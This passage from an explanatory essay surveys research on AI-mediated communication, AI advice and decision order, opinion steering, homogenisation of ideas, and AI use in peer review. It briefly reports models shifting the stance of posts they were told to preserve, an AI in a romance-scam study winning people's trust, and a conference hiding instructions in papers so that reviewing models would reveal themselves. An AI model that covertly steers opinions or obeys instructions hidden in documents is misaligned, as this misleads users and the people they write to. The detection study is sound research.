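| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start. Those who got it late had only about three minutes to use it, and 38 percent of them reported using it little or not at all. With 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about a point higher than those who had the chatbot from the start. The overall interaction between time and access was clear, but the individual differences at 30 minutes were not statistically significant, so the benefit of starting alone is less certain than the benefit of early access with 10 minutes.

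The essays may explain why extra time helped some people more than others. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who started alone made about two more such arguments with 30 minutes than with 10. People who had the chatbot for the first third of their time made only 0.28 more, even though the longer session gave them 20 minutes without it. They had mostly used it to check or summarise the documents, not to make the decision, but even a summary can determine which points a person goes on to consider.

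With 30 minutes, people with late access scored no higher on their essays than people without a chatbot, but their essays were less one-sided. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 3.42 with late access and 4.41 with no access, while the total number of arguments was about the same. One participant had written only against the offer, then asked the chatbot whether to accept it. The reply listed advantages as well as drawbacks, and the participant added that the deal would bring immediate financial relief and end the litigation. Going first therefore has a benefit besides catching errors, because someone who has already worked out one side of a question can use the model to find the other.

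### Keeping the two answers separate

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in how much the model's mistakes affect the measured outcome. Yan reported results for wrong advice separately and found a large benefit from answering first. Xu and colleagues used an AI that was right on most images, and Everett and colleagues used one that scored 87 percent alone. When errors are that rare, catching more of them barely raises the overall average. The order may still matter a great deal to the few patients the model misdiagnoses.

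A second difference is whether the AI had access to the person's answer. Yan had fixed the recommendations in advance, and Xu and colleagues' classifier received only the image, so neither could adapt to what the participant had just decided. Everett and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot can, so the protection in Yan's experiment may not extend to people who type their answer into the prompt and ask for a second opinion.

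The clinician and the model have to work without seeing each other's answers if the two answers are to be independent. The clinician can write down a diagnosis and give the model only the case, in a new conversation. A program could enforce this by running the model on the case alone and hiding its reply until the clinician has saved an answer. Comparing the two answers is then a separate step.

That step needs care too, because Agudo and colleagues' participants often gave up a correct judgement once they saw the AI's rating. Saving the first answer at least records the disagreement, so a colleague can examine it, or it can prompt the clinician to reread the case. The same record would help researchers who have five people check a model's labels, because only the labels people chose before seeing the model's could not have been influenced by it.

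For everyday work, the procedure can be as simple as writing a short note. Before opening the draft reply to the client, the project manager could write down "end of next week, apologise, explain the invoice". If the draft promises this Friday and leaves out the invoice, the manager will notice both. If the manager has forty emails to answer and little time, the note may be worth writing only for the few in which a wrong promise would be expensive.

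## Messages between people

The client doesn't see the project manager's note or the model's draft, and has to judge the manager only by the message that arrives. In 2020 the researchers Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy named this situation AI-mediated communication. The term covers communication between people in which an AI system writes, changes or suggests the messages.

### One reply in four stages

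Suppose the manager answers the question about the invoice, and the email programs at both ends help. The manager taps the suggested reply "Sorry about this, I'll look into it" and adds a sentence. The table shows what happens to the message next.

| Stage | Text | What the manager can no longer see | What the client can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested reply | "Sorry about this, I'll look into it. The mistake was ours, but I doubt we can fix it before the 20th." | how they would have begun without the suggestion | whether the apology was the manager's idea |
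| Rewritten tone | "Thank you for your patience! We're working on the invoice and hope to have it ready by the 20th." | their own wording, once they accept the new version | the admission, and the doubt about the date |
| Summary for the client | "Invoice ready by the 20th." | which parts of the message reached the client | that the date was only a hope |
| Automatic answer | "Great, thank you!" | whether the client has read anything | what the assistant accepted for them, unless they check |

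The manager now thinks the client has accepted a delay, while the client expects a corrected invoice on the 20th. The automatic answer hides this misunderstanding, which the client's answer would probably have exposed in an ordinary exchange.

A rewrite can also shift an opinion that the user wants to keep. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of posts that people had labelled. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models mostly leaned the same way. Some of the shift may be tone, since an upbeat rewrite could score as more supportive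 without making a new claim. But the lean in favour of abortion weakened, and even reversed, when the researchers gave the models a more conservative viewpoint, so the score does respond to opinion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then calculated what such edits could do in a network where people influence each other repeatedly:

next opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average of the opinions that the person reads

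Here, s is the person's stubbornness, and the AI has already altered the opinions the person reads. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50 with a stubbornness of 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. A single edit takes a post from 0.50 to 0.53. Readers then write their next posts from a slightly higher opinion, the AI moves those too, and opinions eventually settle near 0.59, a total shift almost three times the size of one edit. This result is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes that every message passes through the same AI.

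The same researchers also tested "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the model Grok to add context for readers. On abortion, Grok's context supported the post's side more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model.

People may not notice that a model is answering them. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a 2025 study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages with a person and a language model for seven days without knowing that one was a machine. They trusted the model more and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. They had evidently noticed differences but had no reason to ask what caused them. The study is small, and both partners were trying to win the participants'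 trust, which an ordinary email assistant wouldn't do.

### Suggested replies before chatbots

Short suggested replies were common long before ChatGPT. By 2017 they made up 12 percent of the messages people sent through Gmail, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023). The paper's two experiments used such replies and are now mostly of historical interest, but they separate the effects of using AI from the effects of being thought to use it.

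In the first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The researchers decided at random, separately for each person, whether Google's suggested replies would appear. People who saw the suggestions sent 10.2 percent more messages per minute, and suggestions made up 14.3 percent of messages.

Afterwards, participants rated their partners and guessed how often those partners had used suggestions. The more someone suspected a partner of using them, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated that partner, and the less close they felt. But when partners used more suggestions because they had been randomly assigned access to them, participants rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them. The researchers used the random assignment to estimate this effect because people who choose to use many suggestions may differ from those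 who don't.

The two results are compatible because suspected use correlated only weakly with real use (0.22). The result on suspicion is also weaker evidence, since a curt partner might both get a low rating and sound like a machine.

People also wrote more positively when their partner used more suggestions, even in messages they typed themselves. The evidence for this was weaker in the second experiment, in which 291 pairs received Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did, but Google's didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having none. The differences nearly vanished when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis, so in this experiment the suggestions changed the tone mainly because people sent them.

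There seems to be no direct replication with current models, but a small experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) hints at a different result. Participants felt closer to the person they were emailing when they wrote without AI than when they produced the reply by answering an AI's questions.

### Suggestions that change who talks to whom

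In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied group discussions with and without a language model's help. In each session, 6 to 15 Americans discussed a political topic that divided them. They talked in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and after each round they could stay, switch groups or start a new one. In 20 sessions, nobody had help. In another 20, GPT-4o suggested messages that pressed the participant's own view ("individual" assistance). In 20 more, its suggestions also acknowledged the views of others in the group ("relational" assistance). A later comparison condition brought the total to 711 people in 80 sessions.

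GPT-4o wrote 45 percent of the messages with individual assistance and 37 percent with relational assistance, compared with 14 percent for Google's suggestions. People sent 96 percent of the suggestions they used without editing them. About a fifth to a quarter of participants never used a suggestion, but heavy users sent more messages, so the model's wording took up more of the conversation than you would expect from the number of users.

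The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. The correlation is 1 if people join only those who agree with them and about 0 if opinions mix at random. It fell by 0.135 with relational assistance, a significant improvement on the sessions without AI. Individual assistance did not change it significantly, although the groups' opinions moved further apart. Only 6 percent of participants changed their position during a session, so the mixing came from people's choice of group rather than persuasion.

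Relational assistance also made the conversation more positive, which probably helped people stay with those who disagreed with them. Another group saw only a permanent instruction to acknowledge others' points and look for common ground. Their messages became slightly more positive, but segregation stayed the same. This group took part months after the others, so the comparison isn't randomised.

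The favourable result depended on the researchers' instructions to the model. They told the individual assistant to reinforce the participant's position even if it was divisive, so that assistant is a poor stand-in for ordinary products. Participants who stayed because the others seemed considerate also could not tell how much of the consideration came from GPT-4o.

### Apologies and arguments

Using an AI's wording matters more in an apology to a partner than in a polite message at work, because the effort of finding the words is part of the apology. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice about communicating with others. They were happy to let it write polite messages at work. With partners, friends and family, they mostly asked for advice and then wrote the message themselves, because the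 AI's wording sounded artificial.

Interviewees said the AI's advice calmed them down, gave them confidence and helped them see the other side. One woman had lost all her money in a scam and felt that her parents blamed her. The AI suggested that they were worried, and she later explained her feelings to them, which eased the tension. About half of the interviewees saw little or no effect on their relationships. Those who saw an improvement tended to use AI less over time, partly because they had learned to handle such situations themselves.

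Some interviewees wondered whether the better communicator they became with the AI's help was really them, or feared that everyone would end up solving problems in the same way. Many valued the AI as a neutral third party, but its neutrality is doubtful. Models' answers can shift towards what the user suggests, as they did with the price of a T-shirt, and the AI had only one side's account of the quarrel. Its reading of the parents was therefore a guess, though it may well have been right.

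For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic messages. They call the typical arrangement a covert triad, in which a third party helps write the messages and only one partner knows. Users often argued that the feeling was theirs and the AI had only helped with the wording. Partners who found out mostly disagreed. One woman discovered that ChatGPT had written every card and apology from her husband for months, and the most popular reply to her post objected chiefly to the lying. Another said that the long, emotional messages had begun to sound identical.

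By contrast, most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said they would see a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort. But they used AI themselves and were thinking mainly of advice, while many of the angry partners had received text they believed was personal. Wang and Luppi also searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which turn up more conflicts than cases where AI use went well. The review *Human 2.0?* concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the impression that somebody has outsourced personal effort.

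Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which briefly telling the other person that AI was used made up for only part of the loss in perceived effort and authenticity. They also describe a couple who avoided the problem by using ChatGPT's voice mode together during a recurring argument about chores. The couple asked it to "translate" each side to the other, so both heard what it was told and what it answered.

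### Writing for a model that reads first

People may also write differently when they know a model will read their text. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told 105 people that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the other 103 that a person would. In both groups, the best 30 percent of captions for each photograph earned a dollar. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions from 0 to 9.

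| | Writing for ChatGPT | Writing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who wrote for ChatGPT therefore got lower grades from ChatGPT but slightly higher ones from the students. Length explains the students' grades. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one extra point, so the 22 extra characters in captions written for ChatGPT should have added about 0.22 points, but those captions scored only 0.10 points higher. At equal length, the students, like ChatGPT, preferred the captions written for a human grader. Adjusting for length is slightly unfair to the people who wrote for ChatGPT, though, because writing more was part of how they responded to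 the task.

The researchers treat pasting as a sign of outside help, such as a chatbot. Pasting doesn't explain ChatGPT's lower grades, since the gap remained among captions without pasted text. The difference in pasting depends on fairly few people. Twenty-six participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and about ten extra people who always pasted would be enough to produce the whole difference. Motivation may have mattered too, since people said they would be happier about a high grade when the grader was a person than when it was ChatGPT.

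These participants had to guess what ChatGPT would favour, but someone who writes through the same filter every day can learn it. Suppose the client notices that the manager answers questions from the top of an email and misses those further down, because a model summarises the email and gives more weight to the opening. The client moves the invoice to the first line and later adds "urgent". Once other clients do the same, the manager can no longer use the word to pick out urgent emails, and the developers may change how the model selects what to include. In the meantime, clients who haven't learned to write this way wait longer for a reply. A manager who opens the full email also reads text that the client arranged for the model.

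A human reader can create the opposite incentive. Almog and colleagues cite research by Awuah and colleagues in which people assessing applications to a charity marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT. An applicant who doesn't know whether a person or a model will read the letter first can't easily write one that suits both.

### A model that drafts the common ground

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, openly puts a language model between people and provides some of the best evidence that doing so can help. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain.

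In a group, usually of five people, each member writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model writes many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which statements the group sees. The members rank these statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system then produces revised statements, and the group votes again.

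In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and also wrote a statement, with a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

The discussions also brought people closer to agreement. The researchers took the share of a group on the larger side, subtracted the share on the smaller side, and found that this figure rose by about 8 points on average. In a group split three to two, it rises by 40 points if one person joins the majority, so the average is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The figure did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. However, groups that preferred the human mediator's statement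 seem to have converged in a similar way, so the procedure may have caused the convergence, rather than the AI.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Critics object to the goal as well as the method. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement such a machine produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas himself did not say deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design gives people a secondary role, since they vote and criticise but the model writes everything they vote on.

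This gives the mediator control over the frame. A statement on the voting age might centre on whether 16-year-olds are mature enough or on whether people who pay tax should have a vote. Members can ask for changes, but they start from the mediator's frame. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

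The 2024 study checked for bias in the model. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, separate groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent. The researchers found no significant link between how far the statements leaned to one side and how opinions moved, and concluded that bias in the model had not caused the shifts. But they measured only how far a statement leaned for or against a proposal, and a statement that leans neither way can still determine which reasons a group considers.

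*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of steering when money was at stake. In groups of three, 879 participants helped divide $7,200 among nine charities after five-minute chats. Language models that led the discussion did not significantly improve agreement, but they moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the models and most often gave inclusiveness as the reason, although people did not contribute more equally when a model led. The steering result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the 5.5-point figure is likely to be an overestimate because it is the largest of many shifts.

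These models took part in a live chat without the Habermas Machine's voting procedure, so the result doesn't show that the machine steers its users. Researchers could test that by giving the same opinions to two versions of the machine, one that frames the voting age as a matter of maturity and one that frames it as a matter of taxation. If the groups using them then endorsed different policies, the critics would be right that the frame influences what people endorse.

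## When many people use similar models

The five members of a Habermas Machine group know that they share a mediator. People who separately ask similar models the same question also share a starting point, but each sees only one answer. They can judge whether the model improved their own work, but they can't tell whether it moved thousands of other people towards the same idea or mistake.

### How better estimates can make a worse average

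Suppose a company asks 100 employees how many days a project will take and uses the average in its planning. The employees' errors have a standard deviation of 10 days and are independent, so some people guess too high and others too low. A model's estimate is 4 days too high, and everyone who asks gets the same figure. Each employee then gives the model a weight w:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × model's estimate

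The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance from the truth:

error of one person = (1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 4²

error of the average of 100 people = (1 − w)² × 10² / 100 + w² × 4²

Without the model, w is 0, one person's error is 100, and the error of the average is 1. If w is 0.5, one person's error falls to 25 + 4 = 29, but the error of the average rises to 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, because averaging reduces the mistakes that differ from person to person but not the mistake that everyone shares.

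The employees are being reasonable. By the earlier formula for the best weight, someone who only wants their own estimate to be accurate should give the model even more weight, about 0.86. If everyone did that, each person's error would fall to 13.8, but the error of the average would rise to 11.9.

The company may also trust the less accurate average more. At a weight of 0.5, the estimates are half as spread out as before, so the usual 95 percent margin of error shrinks from about 2 days to 1, even though the average has moved about 2 days from the truth.

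The loss appears only in fairly large groups. With 18 people or fewer, the model still improves the average, because independent errors don't cancel very well in such small groups. The loss also depends on people's errors being independent, and often they aren't. If everyone underestimates how long meetings take, averaging won't correct the error. The table adds an error that all 100 employees share, and keeps the model's estimate 4 days too high and its weight at 0.5.

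| Error that all the employees share | One person, alone | One person, with the model | Average of 100, alone | Average of 100, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 29 | 1 | 4.25 |
| 3 days too high | 109 | 37.25 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 6 days too high | 136 | 50 | 37 | 25.25 |
| 3 days too low | 109 | 25.25 | 10 | 0.5 |

The model improves the average estimate when people share an error that is larger than the model's or in the opposite direction. A model that has learned from thousands of past projects could easily be less biased than the staff of one optimistic company.

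Using several models also helps if their errors are independent. If the employees split evenly among six such models, each typically off by 4 days, the error of the average would be about 0.92 days, slightly better than without any model. But different companies' models often give similar answers, so six products may have far fewer than six independent errors.

### Why the loss of variety comes late

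An organisation that wants ideas needs them to differ, so that somebody thinks of one that works. In the best-known experiment on this, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers access to AI-generated story ideas. As Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) recount in *Technohybridism*, readers rated these writers' individual stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how this effect grows as more people adopt the same AI. They define a group's variety as the average difference between two texts picked at random. If a share x of the group uses the AI, then:

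variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × D

Here H is the average difference between two texts by people working alone, A is the average for two texts made with the AI, and D is the average for one text of each kind. Average quality, by contrast, changes in direct proportion to x.

Suppose H and D are both 0.6 and A is 0.3. When half of the group uses the AI, the group has half of the gain in quality, but variety has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.525, a quarter of the 0.3 it will lose once everyone uses the AI. If D is larger than H, because the AI's ideas are unlike anyone's in the group, variety can rise at first. A company that tries an AI tool with a few employees could therefore wrongly conclude that variety won't fall when everyone uses it.

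Nguyen and colleagues collected 1,600 short texts on eight tasks to measure these quantities. One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People working alone suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the AI, a version of Qwen3, all involved dark matter or something like it.

Copying the AI's answer gave the highest quality and the least variety. Variety was higher when people edited the AI's draft or had the AI finish theirs, but still below that of people working alone. Texts got better ratings when a person wrote the draft and the AI finished it than the other way round, but of the two, only starting from the AI's draft saved people much effort. Nguyen and colleagues also report that closer back-and-forth with the AI and a mix of AI policies helped preserve variety.

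*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) compared stories written and revised only by people with stories written and revised only by an AI. The human stories scored 0.53 for variety and the AI stories 0.19. The human stories also moved further from one theme to another over successive revisions, so the gap isn't limited to first drafts.

### Indian writers with an American default

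Losing variety can also mean that one group's way of writing gives way to another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short English texts about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants saw inline suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour any culture, but the first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

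The average embedding similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier that guessed the writer's country from the text was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. For the leave email alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, while always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 percent of the time. That result is the most informative because the email gave people little reason to name a dish or a festival, so the classifier must have relied on how they wrote. But it is based on about 120 emails in total.

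The suggestions changed how people described things more clearly than what they chose to write about. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 who had them, nearly the same share. Three Indians chose sushi, all of them with suggestions. On Diwali, one person writing alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who accepted suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival.

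To see which group moved towards the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions brought the Indians' texts closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, so the evidence that the groups converged is stronger than the evidence about which group moved. The groups were also small, and counting each text in dozens of comparisons makes the results look more certain than they are.

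The Indian participants also got less from each suggestion. They took 53 percent of their text from the model, compared with 42 percent for the Americans, and had to modify suggestions more often, but they saved roughly the same amount of time.

### Getting the variety back

Ideas can be less varied without being worse. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' and GPT-4's ideas for new products that had to appeal to college students and cost less than $50. When potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth. GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. Most of this difference was in the content, since rewriting all the ideas in the same style reduced it by only 10 to 20 percent.

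They then tried ways to restore variety. The scores in the table are 1 minus the average similarity of 100 ideas, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
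| GPT-4o, asked for many ideas at a time | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make its ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, a new session for each idea | 0.452 |

Several later models did much better than the original GPT-4, and four companies' models pooled together came so close to the students that the difference could be due to chance. But progress was uneven, and OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newest models tested, kept proposing desk organisers. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the bolder ideas had the same novel features, such as an added scent.

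The last row matters most for separate users. A model asked for 100 ideas in one conversation can avoid repeating itself because the earlier ideas are part of the prompt. When 100 people each ask for one idea in their own conversation, the model has no information about what the others received. The experiment used the same prompt every time, while real users word their requests differently and mention their own circumstances. The good result for personas suggests that such differences help, but only if people include them in the prompt.

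Personas don't always make a model's output more varied either. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier contest for sustainable business ideas and found that random personas had made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons. The language a model writes in may matter. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that models writing as people whose first language wasn't English produced more varied metaphors in that language than in English. The gain was small for Claude and Qwen and larger for GPT-4o mini.

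People can also restore variety themselves if they have a reason to. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two preregistered trials in which some participants wrote alone and others with GPT-5 mini. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for technical quality.

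The AI's first full drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". Participants changed them a great deal, and by the embedding measures the first drafts were on average 43 percent more similar to one another than the final texts. Even so, in 19 of 28 tests the final texts were significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone. In the camera trial, the originality bonus increased variety among AI users on six of seven measures. The story trial's results were in the same direction on most measures, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

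People offered a bonus for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text. Participants who copied little generally wrote texts as varied as those of people writing alone, but they chose how much to copy and may have had more ideas of their own to begin with. More experienced AI users tended to keep more of its text.

### Peer review at two conferences

Scientific conferences ask several researchers to review each paper, partly so that their errors cancel. Suppose reviewers and a model they share have the same errors as the employees and the model in the earlier example. With four reviewers per paper, using the model would lower the error of their average from 25 to 10.25. But the model would misjudge the same kind of work in thousands of papers, so the mistakes would affect everyone who works in a way it undervalues, rather than a few unlucky authors.

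Peer reviewers quickly began using language models. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran about 70,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) through the detector his company sells, which classified 21 percent of them as AI-generated. ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model.

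Abdulhai and colleagues, whose work on essays showed models changing what writers argued, also compared pairs of these reviews for 9,000 papers. In each pair, Pangram had labelled one review as human and the other as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The paper's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages are 0.3 apart.

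The reviews also differed in what they praised and criticised. A language model used to classify their contents identified clarity as a strength in 17 percent of the human reviews and about a third less often in the AI-generated ones. Human reviewers also commented more on a paper's relevance. The AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss reproducibility, and 84 percent more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale. If these differences reflect how the models rate papers, authors have an incentive to run larger experiments and less reason to write clearly.

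Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found much less in a randomised trial at another large AI conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. They took 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to some AI use by reviewers and moved a random tenth to a stricter policy that banned it. The rest stayed under a permissive policy, which let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

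| | AI use banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The researchers also randomly assigned individual reviewers to the two policies and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. Scores again hardly differed. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer in the comparison of papers and 5.5 percent longer in the comparison of reviewers. The senior researchers who oversaw the process rated these reviews slightly higher in the comparison of papers, partly because they were longer, but not in the comparison of reviewers.

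### Why the two studies disagree

ICLR reviewers chose for themselves whether to use AI. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI users had better papers to review, but the reviewers may still have differed. Someone who lets a model write the review may be short of time or less familiar with the topic, and might have given a generous score even without AI.

The labels are uncertain too. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested detectors on reviews from 2017 or earlier and on AI versions of them. Pangram labelled none of the untouched human reviews as AI-generated, and 3.1 percent of those that a model had only polished. This kind of polishing can't explain the figure of 21 percent, even if every reviewer did it. But Pangram also labelled as AI-generated 92.6 percent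 of the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's key points, although the person had supplied the main judgements. Saha and colleagues therefore think that the 21 percent probably overstates how many reviews were entirely a model's work. The ICLR comparison may also include many scores that a person had decided on before the model wrote anything.

The ICML trial avoids the problem that reviewers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, but it randomised the policy rather than the use itself, and many reviewers ignored their policy. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 people involved in the conference, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5 percent under the permissive policy admitted to a use it prohibited. The conference had also hidden instructions in the papers that would make a model insert two unusual phrases into its review.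 Those phrases appeared in only about 1.5 percent of the reviews under the ban, but this test catches only reviewers who upload the paper to a model and leave the phrases in.

Pangram labelled 48.2 percent of the reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4 percent under the permissive policy, so the choice of policy changed the type of only about 13 reviews in 100. If an AI-generated review scores 0.3 points higher, as at ICLR, the average score would be only about 0.04 points higher under the permissive policy. The comparison of reviewers couldn't have detected a difference that small, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.07.

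The comparison of papers is more precise and gives some evidence against an effect as large as ICLR's. In that comparison, the share of human-written reviews differed by about 22 points. An effect of ICLR's size would have produced a gap in scores of nearly 0.07, but the observed gap was 0.01. However, many of the reviews that Pangram didn't class as human were mixed, and the conferences use different scoring scales. The trial is good evidence that permitting limited help doesn't noticeably change scores or decisions. It provides little evidence about what happens when a model forms the judgement, because both policies prohibited that.

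Neither the scores nor the acceptance rates show whether reviewers started looking for the same things. If half the reviewers became more generous about large experiments and stricter about unusual ones, the average score could stay at 3.32 while different papers got in. Kim and colleagues could check this by applying the ICLR study's analysis of strengths and weaknesses to their randomised groups.

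### What goes back into the training data

If developers train new models on text that current models helped write, the new models could learn the current models' defaults as part of how people write. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that researchers used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by the end of that year models had helped write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases.

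Rare ideas could disappear when models learn from text written by other models. Suppose one text in 1,000 compares time to a loom, and a model learns to use the comparison exactly that often. If the model writes 1,000 new texts, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions a loom (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If none does, a second model that learns only from those texts can't recover the idea. A common comparison, such as time to a river, would almost certainly survive.

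Experiments have produced this result, which researchers call model collapse. According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the rare parts of the original data disappear when models train indiscriminately on other models' output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can avoid collapse by adding the new text to the human text instead of replacing the human text with it. In the example, the second model could then still learn from the original sentence about the loom. Developers still have the older human text, so they can easily avoid the conditions that produce the worst collapse.

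This feedback may have already narrowed the models people use, but that is still a conjecture. The evidence so far is mixed. Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied ideas from some newer models than from GPT-4, while Qiu and colleagues found that recent models had mostly become more repetitive but less like one another. Developers also change many things besides the data between models, so neither trend shows what the feedback contributed.

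Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that feedback can also run through people, without any retraining. Someone reads a model's phrase and uses it in a report, and a colleague picks it up. They cite Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared, and that people adopt a chatbot's word choices after a brief exposure. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which people's output stayed more uniform after they lost access to the AI. These findings make it plausible that words and habits spread this way. The larger claim, that this narrows the ideas a society can easily express, is theoretical, and language also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

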